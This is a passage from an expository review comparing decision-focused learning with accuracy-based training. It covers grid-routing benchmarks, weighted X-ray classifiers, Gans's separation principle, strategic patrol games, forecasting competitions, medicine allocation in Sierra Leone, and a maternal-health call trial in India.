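*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) extends the comparison to continuous decisions with nonlinear costs. Liu lists it, along with the work by Hu and colleagues, among the studies that explain why decision-focused methods learn more slowly when the model is correctly specified. The general reason is that turning a forecast into a decision, and the decision into a cost, discards much of the information in the data.

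### When the model is wrong

A trip with $x = -0.9$ is informative about a cutoff near 0 only if the relationship is a straight line between those two points. If it isn't, distant trips mislead the modeller, as they did with line A in the snow example. More data would not have helped, because minimising squared error would still have given the same wrong cutoff. Decision training gives little weight to cases where the right action is obvious. This wastes useful data when the model is correct, but it stops those cases from distorting the decision when the model is wrong.

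Hu and colleagues tested this on routes across a five-by-five grid, with travel costs that depended on five features through a polynomial of degree 5. Minimizing the decision loss itself was too slow, so they used the SPO+ loss from the last section. They tried three kinds of model on 50 to 1,000 training cases, repeating each test 50 times:

| Model | Which training led to better routes |
|---|---|
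| The correct polynomial terms | Accuracy |
| A linear model, which could not represent the true costs | SPO+ |
| A flexible "kernel" model, which can approximate most smooth curves | Accuracy |

The kernel model is the most relevant to practice, since modellers rarely know the correct formula but can often use a flexible model. When trained for accuracy, it gave routes only slightly worse than those from the correct formula. With the linear model, training with SPO+ gave better routes than training for accuracy, but they were sometimes still poor. A modeller using a linear model may therefore gain more from changing the model than from changing the loss.

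The kernel result calls for caution for two reasons. With more than 500 cases, Hu and colleagues had to fit the SPO+ version with a less exact algorithm, which may explain some of the gap. A flexible model also doesn't always get close enough to the truth, as the test on game maps in the last section showed.

A modeller may also have good reasons to keep a simple model. For example, if doctors or managers need to understand how a forecast was made, a small decision tree may be the only acceptable option. Hu and colleagues consider this a good use for decision training, which at least aims for the best decisions a small tree can produce. They also note that accuracy training is harder when costs are nonlinear, because it may have to learn a whole probability distribution instead of a mean.

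### When the costs change

Line B, which had the worse fit, led its user to the right road on all six snow trips when the main road took one hour. Suppose roadworks raise the main road's time to two hours. Line B never forecasts more than 1.3 hours for the side road, so its user now takes the side road on every trip, including the two when that road is snowbound. The total decision loss is 1.0 + 1.6 = 2.6 hours. Line A forecasts more than two hours for exactly those two trips, so its user makes no mistakes.

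Line A's lower squared error makes it the safer choice for someone who doesn't know what the main-road time will be, although it won't be better for every possible time. Line B fits one particular choice, and the modeller would have to retrain it whenever the main-road time changed.

### X-rays with errors weighted 99 to 1

Decision training can do worse than training for accuracy even when the harm from each kind of error is fixed and known and the model is very flexible. Missing a case of pneumonia is much more harmful than a false alarm, so developers of diagnostic models often give errors on patients with pneumonia more weight in the training loss. Elkan, as mentioned earlier, advised training on the data as they are and accounting for the harm from errors afterwards. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches.

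They used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labeled with a single disease or with no finding. They trained a 121-layer neural network to give a probability for each possible label, and in separate tests gave one disease 99 times the weight of every other label. They did the same with a different kind of network on two standard collections of everyday images, giving extra weight to the hardest category in each (cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100).

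One version of each network minimized the weighted log loss. The other minimized ordinary log loss, and the researchers then adjusted its probabilities with a formula. If $q_y$ is the network's probability for label $y$ and $w_y$ is that label's weight, the adjusted probability is

$$p_y = \frac{w_y\,q_y}{\sum_k w_k\,q_k}$$

In a yes-or-no diagnosis that gives pneumonia cases a weight of 99 and other cases a weight of 1, adjusting a 1% probability of pneumonia for the weights raises it to 50%. If the 1% is correct, 50% minimizes the weighted loss, so the adjustment fully accounts for the weights without retraining the model.

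The table gives averages over five training runs. The weighted score counts correct classifications according to their weights, so higher is better.

| Label with extra weight | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Weighted score, weighted training | Weighted score, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
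| Infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

The networks trained without the weights had a lower weighted loss in every row. Except for infiltration, even the worst of the five unweighted runs beat the best weighted run. Autor and colleagues found the same pattern in a further test on the X-rays that weighted each label by its rarity.

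Without the adjustment, the unweighted network's probabilities for pneumonia did worse on the weighted loss than those from weighted training. Weighted training was therefore better than ignoring the costs altogether.

The evidence about decisions is weaker than the evidence about probabilities. The weighted score improved by 6% for pneumonia and not at all for two of the other diseases. Autor and colleagues had expected smaller differences here, because a probability can improve without changing the classification. Each figure comes from whichever stage of training did best on the test images, which overstates how well both methods perform. Three of the four researchers had earlier studied pneumonia as a yes-or-no question and found a statistically significant but small effect. They think the problem grows with the number of possible labels.

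### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain their results by dividing a network's work into *learning* to tell images apart and *choosing* what to output given what it has learned. The weights push the choice in the right direction, but they also change how much the training loss falls when the network learns something.

Suppose 30% of the patients in a group have pneumonia, and the network could learn to split the group into two halves with risks of 10% and 50%. Without weights, its outputs would go from 30% to 10% and 50%, and learning the split would lower the average log loss by 0.102. With weights of 99 to 1, the best output is 98% before the split and 92% and 99% after it. Because the outputs barely change, learning the split lowers the weighted loss by only 0.008 if the weights are scaled to average 1.

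But a doctor who treats anyone with a risk above 1% would treat both halves of this group, and so doesn't need that distinction either. The account explains worse performance on the weighted loss only if learning to separate a 10% risk from a 50% risk also helps the network with harder cases, perhaps by teaching it what diseased lungs look like. This is plausible, but the experiments compare only the final losses and scores, so they don't show what the networks failed to learn. Autor and colleagues also acknowledge that weighting *increases* the reward for learning when probabilities are extreme.

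A simpler explanation is statistical noise. Only about 0.3% of the training images, roughly 200, showed pneumonia. In a yes-or-no version of the task, weights of 99 to 1 would give those images 23% of the total weight, so the network's estimates would depend heavily on a small sample. Autor and colleagues consider a related argument from regression theory, but object that if it were right, unweighted training would give better results even without the adjustment. This objection isn't decisive, because unadjusted probabilities estimate a different quantity and would do badly on the weighted loss even if they were perfect. Either explanation is a reason to train without the weights and adjust afterwards on problems like these.

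### Two groups that the model merges

A smaller example shows how lost information makes a decision worse. Suppose an unnecessary treatment does 1 unit of harm and a missed case does 99, so the decision threshold is a risk of 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01. Half the patients have a risk of 0.002 and the other half have a risk of 0.03.

| Policy | Cost per person, low-risk group | Cost per person, high-risk group | Average |
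|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only the high-risk group | 0.002 × 99 = 0.198 | 0.97 | 0.584 |
| Treat everyone | 0.998 | 0.97 | 0.984 |
| Treat no one | 0.198 | 0.03 × 99 = 2.97 | 1.584 |

A model that separates the groups lets the doctor treat only the second group, at a cost of 0.584. A model that merges them gives everyone a risk of 0.016, which is perfectly calibrated but above the threshold, so the doctor treats everyone and the cost rises to 0.984. No later adjustment to the model's output can undo this, because the output is the same for both groups.

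*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) examines whether weighted training would cause an algorithm to merge the two groups. In Gans's model, training balances the loss against a penalty for making finer distinctions, which represents limits on data, computing time or complexity. If separating the two groups adds a penalty of 0.005, the modeller's algorithm will separate them only when doing so lowers the average loss by more than 0.005.

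| Training loss | Reduction from separating the groups | Result with a penalty of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 0.0074 | Separate |
| Weights of 1 for cases and 1/99 for non-cases | 0.0034 | Merge |
| Weights of 99 for cases and 1 for non-cases | 0.34 | Separate |

The last two rows use the same ratio of weights and would lead to the same decisions if the model were not penalized for making distinctions. But multiplying both weights by 99 makes the benefit of separating the groups 99 times as large, while the penalty stays the same. Gans proves that weighting the log loss reduces the value of every finer distinction only if neither weight is greater than 1. If either weight is greater than 1, weighted training can produce a more informative model.

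When the condition holds, and one of the two trained models is at least as informative as the other, Gans's main result is that no user can do better with the weighted model than with the one trained for accuracy, whatever that user's preferences. Someone who sees separate risks of 0.2% and 3% can still choose to treat both groups alike, but someone who sees only 1.6% can't recover the separate risks. Gans calls this the *separation principle*, which is to learn accurate probabilities first and then apply preferences.

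The condition limits how much the result can explain. Autor and colleagues scaled their CIFAR weights to average 1, so the weight on cats was about 9.2, well above Gans's limit. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no outcomes. It shows one way weighting can destroy information, but not that this happened in their experiments. To check, Gans suggests calibrating the forecasts from both kinds of training and comparing how widely they spread. If the weighted model's forecasts are not more tightly bunched around the average, some other mechanism is responsible.

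Scale also matters when comparing the two approaches. Changing the weights without changing the complexity penalty also changes how strong the penalty is relative to the loss. A fair comparison requires tuning the penalty separately for each loss, using held-out data.

### When users struggle with probabilities

The separation principle assumes that whoever receives a probability can use it correctly and without effort. Gans cites an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists received well-calibrated probabilities from an AI system. Many overrode its confident predictions with their own less accurate judgments. The radiologists and the AI together performed so poorly that Agarwal and colleagues recommended leaving many cases entirely to one or the other.

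This can reverse the result for the two groups of patients. A doctor who sees risks of 0.2% and 3% may consider both low and treat no one, at a cost of 1.584 per person. Presenting the cruder model as a recommendation to treat everyone would lower the cost to 0.984.

Gans describes the problem in terms of effort, assuming that a more informative forecast takes more attention to use. Building preferences into training is then better when

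$$\text{price of attention} \times \text{information the user is spared} > \text{value of the decisions lost}$$

Users who are short of time or have little training in statistics find it harder to give a tool their attention, so they are more likely to benefit from the simpler one. They may also ignore the more informative one altogether.

The reversal depends on the display being fixed. If the designer can change it, the hospital can keep the accurate model and have the software print "treat" whenever the risk is above 1%. The doctor then has no threshold to apply, and the cost is 0.584. Gans makes the same point about sorting risks into a few broad bands. Users' difficulty with probabilities is therefore usually a reason to change the display, and a reason to change the training loss only if nobody can change the display.

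### Why this doesn't settle the matter for routes and schedules

Supporters of decision-focused learning can reply that Autor and colleagues and Gans studied a different problem. Their models estimate probabilities, and with perfect learning the two approaches would produce identical outputs after the adjustment, so they differ only in how close they get with limited data and computing. By contrast, when a linear model forecasts costs that are not linear, the two kinds of training aim at different forecasts, and the gap remains even with unlimited data. Wan and Liu take the results of Hu and colleagues to suggest that decision-focused methods are mainly useful when the model is misspecified.

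Forecasts are also harder to correct afterwards when there are many actions. With two roads, one new cutoff can be enough. A driver using Line A would choose the right road on all six snow trips by taking the side road whenever the line's forecast was below 2 hours, instead of below 1. The grid problem has many routes, so no single cutoff can correct the choice. A modeller would need to know which forecasts were wrong, in which direction and in which combinations.

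The X-ray results also don't show that every probability model should be trained without regard to the decision. In the tamoxifen comparison described earlier, the most useful model was set up to concentrate on a 2% threshold. Weighted log loss is also only one way of bringing costs into training. Unlike a true decision loss, it still penalizes errors in probabilities far from the threshold.

### When other people respond to the decision

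So far, neither the quantity being forecast nor its consequences have depended on anyone reacting to the user's choice. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (Handina, Diao and colleagues, 2026) considers cases where someone does react. In its example, a ranger forecasts where elephants will be and decides how often to patrol each area. Poachers, who know the patrol plan and where the elephants really are, then choose where to go. The elephants don't respond to the forecast.

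Handina and colleagues prove that in such games a less accurate forecast can lead to a better result than a more accurate one, as it can for a driver with no opponents. They also show that in some games a wrong forecast leads to a better result than a perfect one, which is impossible for someone who acts alone and chooses the best action given the forecast.

Suppose a café owner must decide whether to build a small or a large café, and a rival will then decide whether to open next door. The table gives the owner's profit followed by the rival's.

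| | Rival opens | Rival stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Small café | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Large café | 1, −1 | 3, 0 |

An owner who takes the rival's choice as given will build a small café, because it earns 1 more whether or not the rival opens. The rival then opens, and the owner earns 2. An owner who overestimates demand so badly that a large café looks more profitable will build the large one instead. The rival sees it and stays away, and the owner earns 3.

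The wrong forecast helps only because the owner planned poorly. An owner who knew the true profits and anticipated the rival's response would build the large café without it. For the same reason, a ranger who knows where the elephants are and plans for the poachers' response can't do better with a false forecast. Accuracy still matters in these games, but a small error can do a lot of harm if it changes what the opponent does.

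Handina and colleagues tested this on two simulated games, using GPS tracks of 15 elephants in Namibia's Etosha National Park and passenger numbers at 123 Manhattan subway stations. In both, a defender forecasts the value at risk in each area and chooses a patrol plan. An attacker who knows the plan and the true values then responds. Their "hybrid" method alternates between training for accuracy and training on the defender's payoff, and keeps a new version only if it does better on held-out data. A simpler method trains only for accuracy but uses the same check.

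| Training | Elephants: average error | Elephants: defender's payoff | Subway: average error | Subway: defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.110 | −0.831 | 0.409 | −13.61 |
| Accuracy, with versions chosen by payoff | 0.118 | −0.785 | 0.559 | −13.16 |
| Hybrid | 0.458 | −0.173 | 0.736 | −12.58 |

The hybrid's forecasts of elephant numbers had four times the average error of forecasts from models trained for accuracy, but its patrols cut the defender's losses by about four-fifths. In the subway game, its patrols cut losses by about 8%. The much simpler method of choosing among accuracy-trained models by their payoff achieved 44% of the hybrid's improvement in the subway game and only 7% in the elephant game.

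These attackers always know the true values and choose their best response. Real poachers would have to guess where the elephants are, and might not know how often the ranger patrols each area. A ranger who trained a model against the simulated poachers would be relying on assumptions about their behavior as well as the costs in the game, and the advantage might not carry over to poachers who behave differently.

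## Accuracy and decision quality in competitions and deployments

Benchmarks on synthetic problems show that a more accurate forecast can lead to a worse decision. It is harder to tell how often this happens in practice, because real-world studies differ in what they change. Some rescore finished forecasts by the profits or costs they would have led to, which tests the evaluation metric. A few train the same model with two different losses and act on both sets of forecasts. Others replace an old system with a new one, as the monsoon program did, so better data or planning could explain an improvement as easily as the training loss.

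### Interest rates and share prices

Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why companies paid for professional interest-rate forecasts whose errors were often about as large as those of a naive rule. They calculated the profits from trading on forecasts of US Treasury bill rates and found little relation between those profits and the size of a forecaster's errors. Profits were more closely related to how often the forecaster got the direction of the change right.

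Suppose the rate is 5% today and a trader bets on whether it will rise or fall. One forecaster predicts 5.1% and another predicts 4%. If the rate falls to 4.8%, the first forecaster is off by 0.3 points but loses the trader money, while the second is off by 0.8 points and makes a profit. Today's rate plays the same role as the main road's travel time did for the driver. The study changes only how the forecasts are scored, so it doesn't show whether a model trained to predict direction would have earned more.

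*The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) reports that the first five M competitions, in which teams forecast the same data, judged forecasts only by their accuracy, including, in the last two, how well they expressed uncertainty. The sixth also evaluated investment decisions. Every four weeks for a year, teams gave the probability that each of 100 shares and funds would rank in the top fifth by return, the next fifth and so on, and they also chose a portfolio. The organizers scored the two separately and found only a limited connection between the submitted forecasts and portfolios.

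Accurate forecasts may still be useful to investors. Each team designed its own portfolio, so a good forecaster could invest badly or ignore the forecasts. A year of returns is also a noisy measure of skill. A portfolio whose expected yearly advantage over the market is half the standard deviation of that advantage will still trail the market in about three years out of ten.

### When smaller errors lower costs

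The fifth competition, M5, used daily sales of Walmart products, and its main contest ranked teams by a measure based on squared error. *The M6 forecasting competition* points out that M5 could also have measured the forecasts' effects on a shop's stock, such as storage costs and how often customers found what they wanted. *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, by Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, examines how the two are related in the M5 data. Running finished forecasts through an inventory calculation tests the accuracy metric, since the models don't change.

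For products that sell steadily, there is a good reason to expect the two to agree. Suppose a shop's forecast errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the shop adds the best safety margin to each order. If $o$ and $u$ are again the costs of one unit too many and one too few, the expected cost of ordering the wrong amount is

$$(u+o)\,\varphi(z)\,\sigma$$

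where $z$ is the safety margin measured in standard deviations and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. With the festival stall's costs of $1 and $9, this comes to about $1.75 times $\sigma$. A model with errors half as large would halve the cost, so ranking models by squared error would also rank them by cost.

The agreement depends on every model's errors having the same shape. It can fail for products that sell only occasionally, where absolute error favored a forecast of zero. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026) is a decision-aware benchmark for this kind of demand. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) evaluates demand forecasts on retail data by their effect on inventory. It advises planners to consider cost and the share of demand they can fill, as well as accuracy, when shortages and unsold stock have different costs.

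### Dividing scarce supplies in an epidemic

Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, scored epidemic forecasts by a decision that health officials might use them for. Suppose officials have $K$ doses of a treatment to divide among several states. If $Y_i$ is the number of patients in state $i$ and $a_i$ the number of doses it gets, the officials want to minimize the expected number of patients who go without:

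$$\min_a \sum_i \mathbb{E}[\max(Y_i - a_i,\,0)] \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i a_i \le K$$

The best plan gives every state that receives doses the same chance of running out. If one state had a higher chance than another, moving a dose to it would lower the expected shortage. A forecaster's score is the shortage this plan would have led to, given the actual number of patients.

In this made-up example, officials have 100 doses for 120 patients, so at least 20 patients must go without. The officials divide the doses in proportion to the forecasts, which is the best plan if the uncertainty about each state grows in proportion to its forecast.

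| | State 1 | State 2 | Total forecast error | Patients without a dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual patients | 80 | 40 | | |
| Forecaster A | 160 | 80 | 120 | 20 |
| Forecaster B | 60 | 60 | 40 | 30 |

Forecaster A predicts twice as many patients as there are but gets each state's share right, so the officials who use its forecast allocate the doses as well as possible. Forecaster B's error is a third of A's, but its forecast leads the officials to send state 2 ten doses it doesn't need.

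Gerding and colleagues applied their rule to forecasts of COVID-19 hospitalizations in the United States. The rule could rank forecasters substantially differently from the weighted interval score, a standard accuracy measure for this kind of forecast. As with the interest rates, only the metric changed, and nobody distributed supplies using the forecasts. The new ranking also would not suit every official. Someone deciding how many doses to buy, for example, would do much better with forecaster B.

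### Medicines in Sierra Leone

*Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes a system with nearly the same objective, which a team from the University of Pennsylvania and the government of Sierra Leone built and used to distribute medicines. Since 2010, the country has offered free care to pregnant women and children under five. Most of the medicines are donated, and the National Medical Supplies Agency distributes them quarterly. Some facilities received more than they could use while others ran out, and officials estimated that about 42% of facilities' requests went unfulfilled.

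The agency had been using an Excel tool that forecast demand from the previous three months' average, which missed seasonal changes such as those caused by malaria. A more elaborate forecast was difficult because, when the team trained its model for the first rollout, it had at most 37 monthly observations for each product at each facility, and many were missing or unreliable. The team also left out months when a facility ran out of a medicine, because the records for those months showed how much the facility had handed out rather than how much patients had needed.

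The team trained one *random forest*, a model that averages many decision trees, on all medicines and facilities together, and another on medical supplies such as gloves and syringes. Seasonal patterns at clinics with good records could then inform forecasts for clinics with poor ones. To guard against bias where records were missing, the team added artificial training cases based on the number of women and children living near each facility. An optimization step then divided the available stock to minimize expected unmet demand.

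### Giving more weight to clinics that may run short

*Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains* (Chung, Rostami and colleagues, 2022), an early account of the project, explains why the team also wanted to change the training loss. If demand follows one pattern at well-stocked facilities and another at poorly stocked ones, a straight line fitted to both has the same problem as the snowbound driver's line A. The well-stocked facilities need no deliveries, so giving them less weight lets the line fit the poorly stocked ones better.

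To find suitable weights, the team used a *Taylor expansion*, which approximates a function near a point by a straight line. Let $L(a)$ be the unmet demand under allocation $a$, let $a^*(\hat\mu)$ be the best allocation if the demand forecasts $\hat\mu$ are right, and let $\mu_0$ be the forecasts of a first model. For forecasts close to $\mu_0$,

$$L(a^*(\hat\mu)) \approx L(a^*(\mu_0)) + \sum_n w_n\,(\hat\mu_n - \mu_{0,n}), \qquad w_n = \sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{\partial a^*_j}{\partial \mu_n}$$

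The weight $w_n$ is the change in unmet demand when the forecast for facility $n$ rises by one unit. It combines how the allocation responds to the forecast with how unmet demand responds to the allocation.

Suppose three clinics with empty shelves share 90 packs of a medicine. The first model forecasts demands of 20, 30 and 40, so they get those amounts, but the true demands are 10, 20 and 50, which leaves clinic 3 ten packs short. Raising clinic 3's forecast by 3 would give it two more packs and take one from each of the others, which have packs to spare, so unmet demand would fall by 2. Raising clinic 1's forecast by 3 would give it two packs it doesn't need and take one from each of the others, including clinic 3, so unmet demand would rise by 1. The weights are the changes in unmet demand per unit of forecast, which are −2/3 for clinic 3 and +1/3 for each of the others.

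A straight line has no lowest point, so minimizing the approximation directly would push clinic 3's forecast up without limit. Chung and colleagues therefore measure each forecast's distance from the true demand $\mu^*_n$ and drop the signs:

$$\sum_n |w_n|\,|\hat\mu_n - \mu^*_n|$$

In the example, errors at clinic 3 now count twice as much as errors at either of the other clinics. In practice, the team replaced the unknown $\mu^*_n$ with observed demand and used squared errors because they are faster to compute. It first trained an ordinary forest and worked out the allocation. It then retrained the forest with more weight on the cases that would have run short under that allocation.

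This needs far less computation than solving the allocation problem at every training step, and it works with any model that accepts weighted data. It is also cruder because, without the signs, a forecast ten packs too high for clinic 3 counts as much as one ten packs too low, although only the low forecast leaves that clinic short. But because the loss still penalizes inaccurate forecasts, the model can't drift toward absurd ones the way line A did after one step of SPO+ training.

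### The reweighting's share of the improvement

Before the rollout, Chung and colleagues compared several methods on past data held out from training, assuming fairly low supplies. They report the percentage by which the new system would have reduced unmet demand compared with each alternative. The table converts these percentages to a common scale.

| Method | Unmet demand (new system = 1) |
|---|---|
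| New system, with reweighted training | 1.00 |
| Same system, trained for accuracy | 1.05 |
| Dividing supplies by population | 1.4 |
| Fitting a separate distribution to each facility and product | 5.6 |
| Forecasting with a three-month average, then optimizing | 8.3 |
| StochOptForest, an existing decision-focused method | 12.5 |
| Excel tool | 50 |

The systems compared in the second row differ only in their training loss. Reweighting reduced unmet demand by 5%, but the published result has no margin of error. Replacing the Excel tool with the accuracy-trained system would have reduced unmet demand from 50 to 1.05, so reweighting accounts for only about a thousandth of the total improvement.

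More accurate forecasts mostly went with better decisions here. The random forest had smaller squared errors than the three-month average or the separate distributions, and left much less unmet demand. StochOptForest, which takes the decision into account in training, did far worse than the accuracy-trained forest. Chung and colleagues think this is because it had to treat each facility's allocation as a separate problem and couldn't learn across facilities. Dividing supplies by population, which requires no demand forecast, came closer to the new system's performance than most of the forecasting methods did.

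Reweighting seemed to matter much more in the 2022 test. For eight essential medicines in a single month, it reduced average unmet demand from 18% to 13% at ten facilities that received large allocations, and from 17% to 11% at ten that received small ones. For several medicines, it reduced unmet demand across all facilities about tenfold. The later test used different products and a model that included the population data, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But if the model had improved, one would expect reweighting to help less, as in the grid benchmark.

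### What the 19% increase measures

In May 2023, the government introduced the system in 5 of its 16 districts, chosen at random. The other 11 kept the existing Excel-based process for that quarter. The government had fixed the control districts' supplies beforehand, and the new system divided the rest among facilities in the 5 chosen districts. Officials could override its recommendations but mostly followed them.

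Nobody records the patients who leave without medicine, so Chung and colleagues measured consumption, the amount that facilities handed out. Demand is the sum of consumption and unmet demand, so if the allocation doesn't affect demand, each extra unit consumed reduces unmet demand by one unit. This reasoning fails if well-stocked facilities give medicine to people who don't need it. The researchers found no evidence of that, and consumption still showed a 16% increase after a deliberately pessimistic correction for changes in how facilities handed out medicine.

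The main estimate, a 19% increase, comes from synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights the control facilities so that their consumption follows the same trend as the treated facilities' before the rollout, then compares how the two groups changed afterwards. Comparing facilities near district borders gave 21%, and comparing the medicines in the system with products that the agency still allocated in other ways gave 18%.

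The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The estimated increase in consumption was 0.116 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.046. In percentage terms, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4% to 34%. Another analysis, which accounted for how closely districts had followed the recommendations, found almost the same increase, 0.115 standard deviations, but Chung and colleagues used a different conversion and reported it as 37%. Both calculations treat facilities as the units of analysis, although the government assigned whole districts, so the interval could understate the influence of an unusual event in one of the five treated districts.

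The rollout compared a new system with the old one. The treated districts got cleaner data, better forecasts, reweighted training, an optimized plan and direct allocations to facilities. To isolate the effect of the reweighted training, the government would have had to give some districts the same system trained for accuracy. Even then, a difference would have been hard to detect. If a fifth of demand went unmet under the accuracy-trained system, reducing unmet demand by 5% would raise consumption by just over 1%, while the standard error of the 19% estimate is about 7.5 percentage points.

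The choice of objective probably mattered more than how the model was trained. If the team had minimized the number of *stockouts* (cases in which a facility runs out of a product), the best plan would have been to send nothing to a few large facilities and keep all the others full. Under the objective the team chose, consumption rose 36% at hospitals and larger health centers, while the 10% increase at small health posts was not statistically significant. The 4.6% drop in stockouts was also not statistically significant. In *Behind the Paper*, one of the researchers recalls wondering whether to prioritize rural clinics or larger facilities, then learning on field visits that small clinics were often closed and that patients traveled to larger ones when they urgently needed care.

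The government extended the system to the whole country the next quarter. According to Penn Today, it now supports decisions on more than 70 products and costs $30 a month to run. At that price, the government can justify keeping the system without knowing which part of it produces the benefit.

### Calls to new mothers in India

A 2022 trial in India did isolate the effect of the training loss. ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit, sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. About 22% of them drop out within three months. Health workers can phone a limited number of women each week to encourage them to keep listening. In *Case Study*, Verma, Mate and colleagues describe the trial, which compared two ways to train the model used to choose whom to call.

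The model counts a woman as engaged in a week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. A neural network uses details such as her age, income and education to predict the probability that she will be engaged next week. It makes four predictions, covering whether or not she is engaged now and whether or not she gets a call. A formula called the *Whittle index* turns these into a priority score that reflects how much long-term listening a call this week is likely to add. Predicting outcomes with and without the call follows the recommendation in the earlier discussion of treatment effects.

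The researchers trained the same kind of network in two ways on the records of 19,000 women. One version was trained to make the observed behavior as probable as possible. Training for the other, decision-focused version calculated priority scores, used past records to estimate how much women would have listened if health workers had followed those scores, and adjusted the network to increase that amount. The team then divided 9,000 women into three similar groups of 3,000. For six weeks, each model chose 300 women a week from its own group to be called, and the third group got no calls.

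The team measured how many weeks of engagement each group lost relative to its starting level. After ten weeks, the group without calls had lost 1,765.

| | Accuracy training | Decision-focused training |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks of engagement saved, compared with no calls | 181 (10%) | 560 (31%) |
| Average error of predicted probabilities, all women | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Average error, women with the highest true priority | 0.37 | 0.35 |
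| Share of the model's top choices who had the highest true priority | 22% | 41% |

The decision-focused model saved about one week of listening for every three calls, compared with one for every ten calls with the other model. Its predictions were worse on average but slightly better for the women who were most important to identify. The "true" priorities are also estimates, based on how women behaved during the trial.

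The evidence that decision-focused training beat the other kind is weaker than the table suggests. Compared with no calls, the benefit was statistically significant for the decision-focused model (p = 0.024) and not for the other (p = 0.48), but this doesn't show that the two models differed. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the difference at about 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight. Verma and colleagues did find significant differences in how women's listening changed after a call. Time spent on each message rose by 17 seconds in the decision-focused group and 7 seconds in the other. But the two models chose different women, and those whose listening had recently lapsed might have resumed without a call.

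In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the trial because the original tests might not have been valid. Standard tests assume that one person's treatment doesn't depend on who else is in the group, but here a woman got a call only if she ranked high enough among the others. The original comparison was also noisy, because it included the 1,200 women in each treatment group who never got a call. Boehmer and colleagues instead compared the women who got calls with those in the control group whom the same model would have chosen.

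The researchers could not establish that the accuracy-trained model's calls had a positive average effect over ten weeks. For the decision-focused model, the lower end of the confidence interval was around zero. The results were clearer for women called early in the trial, when each model was choosing its highest priorities. The decision-focused model's early calls had a significant positive effect. So did the accuracy-trained model's calls in the first weeks, after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. The reanalysis therefore supports the decision-focused model, but it also shows that the accuracy-trained model could identify some women who benefited.

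An earlier trial is another reason for caution about the size of the difference. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a review of the five-year project, reports that in a seven-week trial of 23,003 women, an accuracy-trained model reduced engagement losses by 32% compared with no calls, about as much as the decision-focused model did later. The trials involved different women and different numbers of calls, so this doesn't show that the two methods are equally good. But the results for accuracy training varied as much between trials as the two methods differed within a single trial.

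A single trial with this much uncertainty makes the value of putting decision quality ahead of predictive accuracy plausible, but it doesn't support the review's conclusion that the project "confirmed" it. The project's later research didn't repeat the comparison. A larger study of 34,453 women tested whether decision-focused calls changed health behavior, against a control group that got no calls. Interviewers reached 1,554 mothers three months after their due dates. Among those the model had selected, 31% of the women who got calls were still taking calcium pills, compared with 24% of those who didn't (p = 0.04). For iron pills the figures were 28% and 23%, a difference that could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). These results suggest that the calls can improve health behavior, but they can't show whether an accuracy-trained model would have chosen the women less well.

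## Forecasts that serve many or unknown decisions

The case for training on decision loss assumes that a forecast will serve only one decision. That was true of the medicine deliveries in Sierra Leone, but many forecasts have several users or stay in use after the decision changes. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone has an infectious disease. A probability of infection low enough to let that person go for a walk may be too high to let them work in a nursing home. Doctors may also gain new treatments whose risks and benefits were unknown when the developers trained the model.

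### Leaving the decision to the user

Frank Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, thinks modellers should supply probabilities and leave the decision to the people who bear its consequences. In *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), he argues that a model "usurps the decision maker" when it outputs only "ill" or "healthy", because that output builds in a judgment of how bad each kind of error is and applies the same judgment to every user.

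Harrell argues that doctors usually have more than two options, though they often object that they have to make a yes-or-no decision in the end. If the risk is 40%, a doctor might order another test, or start a drug at a low dose and adjust it later. A yes-or-no label doesn't show which patients are close calls. A probability also shows how likely a decision is to be wrong. If a doctor doesn't treat a patient with a 10% risk of disease, there is a 10% chance that this is a mistake. Harrell makes an exception for tasks like reading printed characters, where there is one right answer and close calls are rare.

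Gans's separation principle supports the same division of labor, and so does the monsoon team's decision to send probabilities to farmers with different risks. But users also need to be able to trust the probabilities. In Harrell's example, the chance of a mistake is 10% only if the model is calibrated.

### What calibration guarantees

Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of rain every morning and is perfectly calibrated. A user with any set of actions and any costs $L(a, y)$ can then do no better than to act as if each forecast were true. The proof takes four steps:

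1. Collect all the days with the same forecast, such as 20%. Because the forecaster is calibrated, it rained on 20% of them.
2. Someone who knows only the forecast can't tell these days apart, so any rule based on the forecast leads to the same action $a$ on all of them. The average cost is $0.8\,L(a, \text{dry}) + 0.2\,L(a, \text{rain})$.
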